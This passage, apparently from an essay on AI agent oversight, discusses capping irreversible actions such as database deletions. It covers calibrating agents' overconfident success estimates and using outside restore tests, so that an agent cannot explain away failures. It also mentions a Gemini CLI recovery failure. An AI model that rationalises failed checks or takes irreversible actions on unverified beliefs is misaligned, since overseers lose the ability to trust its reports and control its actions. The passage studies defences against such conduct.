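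Asking more models may not help much. Before the work began, the three models agreed on whether an attempt would succeed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those agreements were correct. When the researchers told them to look for problems, they agreed in only 44% of cases, and 38% of those agreements were correct. Lin and colleagues list this kind of false consensus as a separate source of uncertainty and suggest recording dissenting views.

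A statistical adjustment based on past results reduced the GPT model's average gap between confidence and success from 42 percentage points to 1, while telling the model to look for bugs reduced it only to 30. But an adjusted agent that succeeds 35% of the time would estimate its chance of success at about 35% on most tasks, which doesn't help it decide which belief to test. Training may do better. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that training on task outcomes turned a weak agent's confidence into a reliable early signal of success. That signal applies to the whole task, though, and the budget requires a confidence estimate for each belief.

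The principal can avoid relying on the agent's figure by taking evidence from outside the agent's context. If 10 of the last 100 backups made by the same job would not restore, the starting confidence should be about 90%, whatever the agent reports, and the cap would allow 25 deletions. An ordinary program can choose databases at random, restore their backups, compare the contents with the originals, and send the result straight to the budget, so the agent cannot explain away a failure. If the test needs a model's judgment, the replays of Mythos 5 suggested that a fresh copy that hasn't been shown the agent's conclusion is better than the agent itself.

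The company also needs outside evidence of the test's accuracy, which it can get by running the test on backups it has deliberately damaged. If the test catches only half of bad backups instead of 90%, the cap should allow 97 deletions after a pass instead of 400.

### What the caps cost

Most beliefs that agents act on are true, so a cap will usually block work that would have gone well. Suppose each deletion gains 1 unit if the backup is current. Making all 400 deletions at once is worth 340 units on average, while stopping at 50 is worth only 42.5. If the agent can run the restore test first, the plan is worth 376 units before any deduction for running the test, which is more than the 340 without a cap. The cap therefore loses a lot of value mainly when no good test exists or the test is slow.

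The simulated purchasing agents faced a similar trade-off. The shared budget allowed all routine purchases before the rush but only 14% during it. After the rush, routine work stalled until the budget was renewed. Allowing a limited number of approved exceptions restored 93% of that work but added $75,000 of exposure. Doubling the budget allowed more purchases, but losses then exceeded the company's limit in 33% of runs.

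Caps interfere less with useful work if they depend on how reversible each action is. In the same study, a budget that counted refundable purchases at less than full price allowed 1.8 times as much value as one that counted every purchase at full price. The agent with 400 databases could move them to a holding area for 30 days instead of deleting them. If restoring one counts as a loss of 0.1 units, the expected loss is 0.005 units per database and 2 units for all 400, so the agent could move them all without a test.

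The lower charge is justified only if recovery still works when the belief is false. Gemini CLI's recovery plan failed because it relied on the same missing folder as the original moves. The holding area must therefore keep the original databases, not copies restored from the doubtful backup. Someone also has to discover the error within 30 days. If the company uses the records only in a yearly audit, the agent should either keep them until the audit or count the full 2 units for each database from the start.
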